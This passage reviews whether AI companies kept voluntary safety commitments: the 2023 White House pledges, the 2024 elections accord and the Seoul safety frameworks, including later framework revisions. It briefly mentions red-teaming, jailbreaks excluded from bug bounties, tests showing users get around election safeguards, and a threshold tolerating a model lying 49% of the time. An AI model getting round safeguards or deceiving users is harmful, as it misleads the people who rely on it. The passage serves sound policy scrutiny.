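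Other criteria are easy to meet. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and question whether such high-level commitments mean much.

The scores also depend on how well a company documents its work. IBM hired an outside firm to red-team its Granite models but received no point for external red-teaming because it gave too little detail. Cohere received the point for taking part in a public contest, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. This difference probably doesn't mean that Cohere's models had more serious outside testing than IBM's.

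### The results

Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 53.3% in the body of their October 2025 conference paper, but 54% in its abstract. The abstract on the journal page still has 52%, a figure from an earlier draft. The figure to use is 53.3%, because the individual scores in the longer version add up to 256 out of 480 points.

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six companies were the six that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The table compares their average on each commitment, calculated from the published grid, with the average for all 16 companies.

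| Commitment | Indicators | All 16 companies | Six forum members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 81% |
| Societal risk research | 4 | 55% | 75% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 83% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 67% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 50% |
| Third-party reporting (bounties) | 2 | 34% | 75% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 23% | 44% |

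The high score for watermarking is partly an artefact of the scoring, because Wang and colleagues gave the full four points by default to the eight companies that had no flagship model producing sound or images. The other eight averaged about 84%, so this was still the best-kept commitment on the public evidence. Apple was the exception, with no points. It had said that it intended to label AI-generated images but had not shown that it was doing so.

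Default points also explain a discrepancy in the scores for model weight security. According to the abstract, companies averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero. The body of the conference paper also has 11 zeros but gives an average of 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company that, as far as the researchers knew, did not develop frontier models. The grid gives Palantir all three points by default, which makes the average 22.9% but leaves only ten companies at zero. If Palantir gets no points, the average is 16.7% and there are 11 zeros. Excluding Palantir seems more sensible than either option, and gives an average of 18%, with ten of 15 companies at zero.

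Judging by the reasons published with the scores, 36 of the 256 points are defaults of this kind. Without those cases, the overall average falls to 220 out of 444, or just under 50%. Defaults also account for half of Palantir's 14 points.

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the difference, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. They suggest that the commitments fit the first group's business better. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Frontier Model Forum, scored 36.7%, below the September average, which supports their suggestion. The forum's members averaged 74.4% and all other companies 40.7%. A small part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because forum membership alone earned two of the information-sharing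 points.

All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum on safety standards because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models before and after release. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every danger on the White House's list. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

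The study doesn't measure whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior. Wang and colleagues scored the companies once, at the end of 2024, with no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that hadn't signed. OpenAI might have earned most of its 25 points without making the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they have done, partly to show what they changed because of the commitments.

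### Scoring silence as zero

The study's most important choice was to give no point where a company had disclosed nothing, so a company's score is the lowest rate of compliance consistent with its disclosures. Suppose a company's documents show that it meets 15 of the 30 indicators and fails 5, and contain nothing about the other 10. It scores 15/30, or 50%, but its true rate of compliance could be anywhere from 50%, if it does none of the 10 undisclosed things, to 83% (25/30), if it does all of them.

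If the company meets a share q of the undisclosed indicators, its true compliance is (15 + 10q)/30. Scoring silence as zero assumes that q is 0. Ignoring the undisclosed indicators and scoring the company on the remaining 20 gives 15/20, or 75%. That assumes q is 0.75, the same as for the disclosed indicators, which is probably too generous because companies are more likely to publicise what they do than what they don't.

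The choice can also change the companies' ranking. A second company that discloses everything, meets 17 indicators and fails 13 would score 57% and rank above the first. But the first company would be doing more than the second if it met at least three of its 10 undisclosed indicators.

The uncertainty in the real study is larger than in this example, because hardly any of the zeros record a known failure. For about half of the 224 zeros, the published reason is essentially that the researchers found no relevant evidence. For most of the others, the evidence they found was too vague or not quite relevant. Apple is one of the few clear failures, since its bug bounty left out AI systems. On weight security, none of the 37 zeros is based on evidence that a company lacked the safeguard. The average of 23% is therefore consistent with almost any level of actual security, and does not show that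 companies leave their models unprotected.

True compliance could even be below the bottom of the range, because the scores rely on companies' own documents, and a company may describe a practice that it has abandoned or never had.

Wang and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that the commitments were high-profile and public, and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They add that the commitments were partly meant to earn the public's trust, which is difficult if the public can't see what companies are doing. They count only the sixth commitment as a promise to publish, but under the first, companies also agreed to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures publicly. Together, these two commitments account for ten of the 30 indicators. On those ten, a company that discloses nothing about a model within scope has broken its promise, so zero is the right score.

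The study's best evidence that companies failed to keep their commitments concerns the promise to publish the results of adversarial testing. Only five of the 16 companies got this point: Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described how they had tested their models but didn't publish the results. A company could reply, though, that its model was below the frontier and so outside the scope clause.

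The defence is weaker for the other 20 indicators. On weight security, a company that withholds details to avoid helping thieves gets the same zero as one with no security. If buyers of security software saw such scores, they might favour the company that revealed too much.

Wang and colleagues answer that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose more without harm. This argument is convincing but limited. Anthropic earned the point for detecting insider threats because its safety policy indicated that it had a programme for this. A thief learns almost nothing from that statement, but the public doesn't learn much either, since a company with a poor programme could publish the same one. An outside auditor who inspected the safeguards in confidence and published only a verdict would be more useful than silence or a general assurance.

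Applying these indicators to every company creates a further problem. The third commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, but Meta and Stability AI publish the weights of their flagship models, so the commitment covers those weights only until release. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to what each company does. For the existing commitments, it would have helped to report how many indicators each company met, how many it failed, and how many outsiders could not judge.

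Scoring silence as zero means a company can raise its score simply by publishing more, so it is a reasonable way to press companies for disclosure. It is a poor way to estimate how many of their promises they have kept, and news reports that quote the average as a compliance rate confuse disclosure with compliance.

### What the companies told journalists

For the first anniversary of the commitments, in July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, which Wang and colleagues' method ruled out. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, the companies had taken technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but there was less evidence of progress on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting.

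Wang and colleagues say that their findings largely agree with Heikkilä's, and on watermarking they do. But the six companies that replied, which are the six forum members in the table, scored 83% on information sharing, 75% on third-party reporting and 81% on public reporting. These scores are all higher than their 67% for red-teaming, where Heikkilä had found more to praise. This may be partly because the information-sharing points were mostly given for forum membership, and a company can join a forum without sharing much.

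Some companies have also published their own accounts of how they kept the commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with several claims in them. Meta counted its public model documents as information sharing, but the researchers gave that point only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty but did not state that it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues preferred Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each commitment beside what the company has done about it. Such a page is still a self-report, but readers can see which action is meant to satisfy which commitment.

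The news outlet Transformer also marked the anniversary with *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, which quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety practices. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The commitment was so vague that a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies". This suggests that scores could overstate the quality of a company's practices as well as understate it.

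The two reviews directly conflict on whether OpenAI's bounty programme covered problems with its models. Stein-Perlman said it excluded them. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both bounty points, saying it had expanded the programme to include model issues and citing a 2023 company document. Unless the programme changed between the two reviews, one of them must be wrong. If OpenAI lost both points, its score would fall to 77% and Anthropic would come first.

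Stein-Perlman also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, one of the dangers that the White House text lists. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company did not test for this specifically but did assess autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor. Wang and colleagues likewise gave both companies a zero for the coverage of their red-teaming, but only because they found no evidence of such tests. Meta's answer confirmed that a specific test was missing, which a search of its documents could not have done.

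Journalists also reported evidence that companies would never publish themselves. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. Wang and colleagues excluded such reports under their rules and scored OpenAI on a different model. A company can therefore get full marks for red-teaming even if insiders think some of its tests were inadequate. An anonymous account is weaker evidence than a dated test log, but nobody outside OpenAI had access to such a log.

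### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the voluntary commitments, which were promises by companies and did not depend on the order. The original text keeps them in effect until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". It doesn't specify whose regulations count, and nobody is responsible for deciding, so companies could disagree about whether a state law or a European one ends their commitments.

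At least one company still cited the commitments after the change. In a file of companies' email responses from the Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, Amazon says it continues to invest in AI safety and security in line with them. This claim would be very difficult to disprove, since any spending on safety would fit it.

In practice, the commitments lost their government backing when the Biden administration, which had asked for them, left office. It had said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, which was the closest the commitments came to supervision. Its web pages on the commitments are now archived under a notice that the material is "frozen in time". The White House accord of 2026 is a separate arrangement.

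Wang and colleagues stopped gathering evidence three weeks before the change of administration, so their scores don't show whether companies became less careful afterwards. The criteria and original scores are public, so someone could score the same 30 indicators again to find out how far disclosure has changed.

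## The 2024 elections accord and promises to "seek"

On 16 February 2024, technology companies at the Munich Security Conference announced an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Eight companies presented it and twelve more signed, including Elon Musk's X, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* now lists 27 signatories, from frontier developers to a chip designer. Most of the commitments are promises to make an effort, so the accord is a good test of whether outsiders can review such promises.

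The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-generated sound, video and images that fake what candidates or election officials say or do, or that mislead people about how to vote. It leaves out text, such as a chatbot's written answer that gives a voter the wrong polling date. It also leaves out research models and products sold mainly to businesses, and the commitments ran only "through 2024".

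### What would break each promise

The table lists the eight commitments, starting with those that are easiest to break.

| The companies promised to | A company would break this by |
|---|---|
| provide transparency about how they address deceptive election content | publishing nothing about it |
| assess their models for the risk of such content | leaving a model in scope unassessed |
| develop and implement technology such as watermarks, and "work toward" labelling AI-generated media | doing no such work (unfinished labelling is allowed) |
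| foster resilience across the industry by sharing good practices and exploring ways to share tools | sharing no practices with anyone |
| continue to engage with civil society groups and academics | ending those contacts |
| support efforts to raise public awareness | supporting none |
| seek to detect such content on their platforms | making no attempt to find it |
| seek to "appropriately address" the content they detect | finding some and making no attempt to deal with it |

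Outsiders can see when a company breaks the transparency commitment. The commitment to assess models also calls for a definite action, but the companies set no date or standard for it and did not promise to publish the results, so only insiders would know if an assessment hadn't happened. The last commitment covers only content that a company has detected, so a company can reduce what it has to address by searching less.

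### The Brennan Center's review

The companies had three opportunities to report. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked them what they were doing. *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024) reports that 20 replied and four did not. Microsoft's reply also covered its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub. In September the AI Elections Accord's website published companies' own accounts in its *Progress Update*. In December the Brennan Center, the legal policy institute that collected the companies' emails, wrote to all 27 signatories.

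It asked each company for a written statement of "the specific actions" it had taken, preferably commitment by commitment, with links to public evidence where available. It did not ask for budgets, dates or test results. The published emails show that companies that had signed both the accord and the 2023 White House commitments were asked about both, and the others only about the one they had signed. The file holds twelve replies, eleven of them from accord signatories replying in their own name. The other is from Palantir, which had signed only the White House commitments.

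The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains how its reviewers scored each company. They compared the company's claims with the examples in the accord, such as using detection software or letting the public report suspected fakes. They rated a commitment "met" if the company claimed to have done most of the examples, "partially met" if it gave only partial or general evidence, and "not met" if it said nothing. They assumed that every claim was true, and were more lenient where the accord only suggested what a company "might" do.

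This is a sensible way to review a promise to seek something, because the examples give the reviewer a list to check. But the companies never promised to follow those examples, so a company with a low score reported little effort but did not necessarily break its promise.

Each company's final score on a commitment was its best from the three rounds, so companies got credit for progress. McAfee, a security software company, was still developing a detector for faked audio when it replied to Warner but had released it by September, so its rating for detection rose from "partially met" to "met". But a single generous reading of one reply could also raise a company's final score.

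The table adds up the final scores from a spreadsheet published by the Brennan Center (2025).

| Commitment | Met | Partially met | Not met or not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek to detect | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Seek to address | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Develop technology | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Engage with experts | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Support public awareness | 10 | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| Foster industry resilience | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
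| Assess models | 6 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Provide transparency | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Companies did best on the two promises to "seek" and worst on the two that are easiest to break. The reviewers' leniency towards loose wording may explain part of this, but promises to try may also be easier to keep than promises to act. Across all eight commitments, companies by their own account met 75 of the 196 that applied to them, or 38%.

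As in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, the low scores mostly reflect missing information. When the three rounds are counted separately, 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report, and the rest went to companies whose reports had skipped a commitment. NetApp, a data storage company, and Zefr, an advertising technology company, never reported and were rated "not met" on every commitment, although Warner's office had never written to Zefr. Here too, not reporting shows that a company broke a promise only where it had promised to be transparent.

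The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) concludes that the lack of mandatory reporting let companies gain goodwill from signing without accounting for what they did afterward. It also finds that outsiders often could not verify the progress companies reported.

### What the companies wrote

The emails are mostly lists of activities. Arm, the chip designer, sent a paragraph about its "continued progress" on technology for tracing where content comes from. Google referred the Brennan Center to its September update for the accord and wrote at length about the White House commitments. Inflection responded to the White House list point by point and wrote nothing about elections. The reviewers still scored its answers against the accord and judged that it had met the commitment to assess its models.

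Two other companies earned full marks for assessing models on similar grounds. The reviewers initially gave Amazon partial credit because its reply to Warner hadn't shown that it evaluated its services for deceptive election content. They raised this to "met" after an email in which Amazon described testing for chemical, biological and other dangers, again without mentioning elections. They raised OpenAI's rating from "not met" to "met" because of a similar passage about general safety testing, although OpenAI discussed its election work elsewhere in the email. If these three ratings are too generous, only three of the 21 companies to which the commitment applied met it in full.

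Some companies gave figures, but usually without the figures needed for comparison. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of five leading politicians in the month before the US election. It did not say how many such requests got through or estimate how many of the rejected images would have been deceptive. TikTok reported that it found over 97% of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity policies before any user reported them. That percentage excludes videos that broke the rules but were not removed, so TikTok could have reported 97% even if it had removed 100 such videos and missed 900.

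Microsoft's email was more informative. The company's American awareness campaign appeared on people's screens more than 30 million times and led to over 20,000 visits to official election websites, or roughly one visit for every 1,500 appearances. But Microsoft's training figures are hard to reconcile. According to the Brennan Center, the company reported 150 sessions with 4,700 participants in its September update, then "hundreds" of sessions with "over three thousand" participants in its January email. The two sets of figures may cover different programmes, but an outsider can't tell.

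Warner had made a similar complaint about the first round of replies, citing a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how companies enforced their policies. Researchers quoted in CyberScoop's *Tech giants reveal plans to combat AI-fueled election antics* also complained of a lack of detailed plans and measurable effects.

### The case for loose wording

The companies might have had two good reasons to promise only to "seek". The first is that the technology was immature. The signatories acknowledged that no combination of watermarks and detectors could remove the risk, and experts told CyberScoop in May 2024 that watermarks were easy to bypass. Adobe told Warner that it did not consider detection tools accurate enough to use and was concentrating on recording the origin of content instead. If the accord had required every company to run a detector, Adobe would have had to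 stay out or use software it didn't trust. An inaccurate detector could also lead a platform to remove genuine footage of a candidate.

The second reason is that more companies will sign a loose text, especially when their products have little in common. A chip designer, a social network and a company that clones voices can all promise to support public awareness, but few specific actions would make sense for all of them. Nobody knows how many would have refused a stricter accord. Still, a long list of signatories is worth less if some of them never report anything.

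A company can record what it tried even when immature technology gives it good reason not to promise a result. Adobe, for example, could have listed the detectors it tested, the dates, the material it used, the error rates and its reasons for rejecting each detector. A reviewer could then distinguish a company that tried and failed from one that never tried. Even under the Global Network Initiative's "good-faith efforts" standard, an assessor examines individual cases.

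If publishing a detector's weaknesses would help people evade it, the company could show the record to an auditor in confidence. The Brennan Center recommends that signatories of future accords pay for independent audits from a common pool, which is also how the economists in Gujarat paid their pollution auditors.

### Rewriting a promise to seek

A social media platform could replace its promise to seek to detect deceptive election content with the following hypothetical pledge:

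> From 1 September to 30 November 2024, we will run a deepfake detector on every public video on our platform that shows a candidate for national office and has over 10,000 views. An outside laboratory will test the detector on 500 fakes and 500 genuine videos, and we will publish the results by 31 January 2025.

Each part of the new wording lets a reviewer with access to the platform's records conclude something more.

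| Wording | What a reviewer could conclude |
|---|---|
| "Seek to detect" | Whether the company did anything at all. |
| A named action: run a detector on videos of candidates | Whether a detector existed and was in use. Scanning ten videos would be enough to keep the promise. |
| An amount: every such video with over 10,000 views | How far the company fell short. If the detector had scanned 150 of 200 videos chosen at random, it covered about 75% of them, give or take six percentage points. |
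| A date: 1 September to 30 November | Whether the detector was running when it mattered. Switching it on the day before the US election on 5 November would be a breach. |
| A measure of results: an outside test with a publication date | Whether the detector worked. |

Suppose the detector flags 300 of the 500 fakes and 25 of the 500 genuine videos, so it catches 60% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos. At those rates, if only 100 of 10,000 candidate videos on the platform are fakes, the detector will flag 60 fakes and 495 genuine videos, and only about 11% of its warnings will be correct. The platform would be wise to have people check the flagged videos before removing any.

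A company that promises to publish its detector's score, rather than to reach a particular score, keeps its pledge even if the score is bad. It can therefore make a promise this specific even when the technology is poor. A bad score would still be embarrassing, which is probably part of the reason companies prefer promises to "seek".

Some requests in Warner's (2026) letters to companies before the midterm elections go partway towards this kind of wording. For example, he asked platforms to keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules. He set no amounts and no deadlines apart from the election, but anyone could at least check whether the database existed.

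### Why low harm is weak evidence

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of any major election in 2024, and Warner wrote that the known attempts to mislead American voters had largely failed to affect the elections. These findings do not establish that the companies kept their promises.

There are other explanations. Perhaps few people tried to make convincing fakes, voters didn't believe them, or ordinary edited videos worked just as well. Low counts of fakes are also ambiguous, because a platform that barely looks for them will find few.

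Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the companies kept their promises. Suppose also that little visible harm was 90% likely if they did and 80% likely if they didn't. Seeing little harm should then raise the observer's estimate only to 53%. These numbers are invented, but the two likelihoods were probably close, because much besides the companies' efforts affected the outcome.

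Harm from election deepfakes would also have been weak evidence that the signatories broke their promises. Someone could have made a fake with software from a company that never signed, and a signatory could have tried hard to detect it and failed. The best-known American case, a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, happened in January 2024, before the accord was signed.

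Testing the products directly is more informative because the results don't depend on what a company chooses to report. Before the 2026 midterms, Norden and Harris (2026), in *The Second AI Election*, tested six popular AI models and showed how easily users could get around their election safeguards. In October, EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reported only one major safety gain in tests of image tools. These tests can't show that a company broke the accord, because it had expired and because a company with weak safeguards may still have sincerely tried to build better ones. In June 2026, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) asked companies to commit to the accord for future elections. It also asked them to publish periodic transparency reports, which the original signatories had never promised to do.

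## The Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to write and publish its own safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. The White House commitments and the elections accord had each used a single text for all signatories.

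The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* also names Mistral, Samsung, Naver and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai). Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* adds G42, from the United Arab Emirates. The official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

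The companies promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to focus on severe risks and explain:

- the thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, defined so that someone could tell whether a model had crossed them;
- the mitigations that would keep the risk below those thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights from theft;
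- what the company would do if a model reached a threshold anyway.

In Seoul, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the thresholds. None of the White House commitments went this far. But each company chooses its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. It may also withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets, though it should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as governments.

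The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks, but said regulation would have to accompany it. An earlier pledge had already given some reason for doubt. At the previous summit, in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly cites a Politico report that three of the four had not provided that access by late April 2024.

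### Who published in time

The promise to publish a framework had a date, so outsiders could check it more easily than almost anything else the companies had promised.

| Company | First framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, days before the Seoul summit |
| Naver | Mid-2024 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | February 2025, in time for the Paris summit |
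| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version that August |
| Mistral, Z.ai | None by June 2026 |

Nine of the original 16 had therefore published a finished framework by the end of the Paris summit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, listed twelve published frameworks that March, counting xAI's draft and those of two later signatories, Magic and Nvidia. It listed none from the remaining four original signatories: IBM, Inflection, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. A week after the summit, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that reviewed the signatories' follow-through, announced that AI companies had fallen short.

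xAI's draft applied only to future models that it was not yet developing. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, missed that date too, and published the final framework on 20 August 2025, six months after the Paris deadline. Mistral and Z.ai still had no public framework almost 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Their only obvious defence is that the Seoul text defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company some way behind the leaders could claim that it had nothing to write a framework about. Having signed a promise to publish one, it would sound odd making that claim.

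A framework could be published on time and still be of little use. Hersey (2025), in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*, quotes Lisa Soder, a policy researcher who told the Paris summit that the new documents were full of phrases such as "we may decide". Cohere's vice president of research, Sara Hooker, said that her company's response centred on privacy, security, data and languages, while others were more concerned with long-term risks that she called "maybe more sci fi". Cohere met the deadline, but the Seoul text had asked for a framework "focused on severe risks", and Cohere's document was about something rather different.

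The thresholds varied just as much. Most are descriptions in words, such as a model that gives meaningful help to someone making a known biological weapon, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether a model has crossed them. xAI's final framework uses numbers instead, such as a requirement that a model lie in fewer than half of the cases in a public test of honesty. Anyone who runs the test can check this, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. The Seoul commitments require each company to have thresholds but let it decide how much danger to allow.

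### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google published its framework on time, but a year later it faced the best-known accusation that a signatory had broken the Seoul commitments. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a system card. It published a six-page card on 16 April and a fuller version on 28 April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating the commitments.

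Google responded in April, when an executive told TechCrunch that the March release was experimental, that the company had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish a model card when it made the model generally available. In August, Google said that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. Google did not specify in that statement whether the outside tests came before the release.

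The accusation is hard to prove under the Seoul text. The companies promised "public transparency" about how they carry out their commitments, but they did not promise a report on each model, and the only deadline they set was for the framework. They also promised to explain "how, if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. Critics could fairly fault Google for explaining this poorly in April, but a poor explanation is not clearly a breach.

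The 2023 White House commitments are a better basis for the complaint, because in them Google promised to publish reports on all significant new public releases within their scope. A model that the public can use looks like a public release, whatever the company calls it. Those commitments have no deadline either, so Google could reply that the April card kept the promise. But people had been using the model for three weeks by then, and a safety report is most useful to them before they start. Google probably defeated the purpose of its promise without clearly breaking the wording.

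The parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the outside testers and give the dates of their tests. Google had not already promised these things, which left room for argument over what "experimental" meant.

### Anthropic's revisions

Google's critics could hold it to a fixed text, but a company can change its own framework. Anthropic has revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, several times since 2023, and two of the revisions show how much a clause can matter.

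Earlier versions of the policy matched dangerous capabilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was for models that could substantially help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It included a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer had to cover "sophisticated insiders", a group that included employees with access to systems that process the weights. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was protecting the model under ASL-3. Anthropic called the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, was not convinced, because outsiders didn't know whether a dozen employees had such access or several hundred. If it was several hundred, the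 standard no longer covered many of the people best placed to steal the model.

The second revision, version 3.0 of February 2026, changed much more than the first. Under the previous version, if Anthropic could not yet give a model the security it needed, it would pause the training of any equally or more capable model until the security was in place. The table compares the previous version with version 3.2, from April 2026, as the Future of Life Institute describes it.

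| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training of comparable or stronger models | The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether to go ahead, on the basis of a risk report |
| Competitors' behaviour | A footnote allowed weaker safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without them | A comparison with rivals can be part of the case for going ahead. If it plays a major role, the board and an independent trust must approve |
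| Stronger safeguards for future models | Requirements for Anthropic | Split into Anthropic's own plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry |
| Regular reporting | Summaries when it released models | Risk reports every three to six months |

Anthropic said it made the change because its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced ahead. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) calls the revision a downgrade under competitive pressure. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across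 the board".

Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause in stages. In 2023, it foresaw loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, a footnote let it consider weaker safeguards if any other developer was about to cross a threshold without adequate ones. The pause was therefore already conditional before Anthropic moved the comparison with competitors into the main text in 2026, though understandably, few people had read the footnote.

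The new version is also stricter in requiring a risk report every few months, which gives outsiders more to examine than a summary at release. METR has since reviewed part of one. But the reports do not replace the old commitment to pause, under which a reviewer could have called it a breach if Anthropic kept training stronger models without the required security. The reviewer would now have to argue that the company's reasons for going ahead were poor.

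### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a similar change to its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas. It would release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards were applied, and would stop developing any model still rated critical. The 2025 version has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". High models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and Critical models need them during development too.

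OpenAI also dropped persuasion, one of the four original areas, from the risks it tracks, and said it would address persuasion through its rules on how people use its products. The 2025 text therefore no longer blocks the release of a model for being dangerously good at political manipulation, as the 2023 text could have.

The most disputed addition lets OpenAI weaken its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not increase, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI argues that strict limits on its own model may achieve little if another developer has already created the danger. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical blog post,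 describes the clause as permission to lower the bar when a rival ships first.

Google DeepMind revised its framework in the same direction. In May 2024, it wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take extra steps such as more precise tests. In February 2025, it added a warning that its use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Since April 2026, the framework has allowed the company to release a model once "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments.

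These companies have a reasonable point about competition. In the race that Han and colleagues modelled, a firm that works safely against an unsafe rival gets nothing, and a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. However, measuring risk against competitors' behaviour can go badly wrong when every company does it. Suppose five companies each have a model that would help terrorists, any one of these models would be enough for an attack, and the chance of an attack is 5% if at least one is available. If the other four have been released, the fifth adds no danger. Each company can therefore truthfully report that releasing its own model adds no risk, although the five together are responsible for the whole 5%.

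One careless company could lead other developers to follow its example, much as a single free rider did in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. Under clauses like these, the developers that followed would still be complying with their frameworks.

### Signs that the frameworks affect decisions

Companies have acted on their frameworks. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them. In 2025 OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that GPT-5's reasoning version had reached the High level, and OpenAI tested its safeguards with outside red-teamers. According to Voss, cybersecurity researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the framework's "Critical" rating, and in August 2026 OpenAI responded by pausing the biggest of its reinforcement-learning runs. Voss's account is a brief item in a trade publication, which is thin evidence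 for such an important claim. If it is accurate, the pause is the best example yet of a framework stopping a company from doing something it wanted to do.

It is harder to know whether a company would have acted differently without a framework. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in most major software. The current Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't cover cyberattacks, which Anthropic addresses in a separate compliance document. So the restriction shows that the company can hold a model back, but it is poor evidence that the policy's thresholds led it to do so.

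### The July 2026 review

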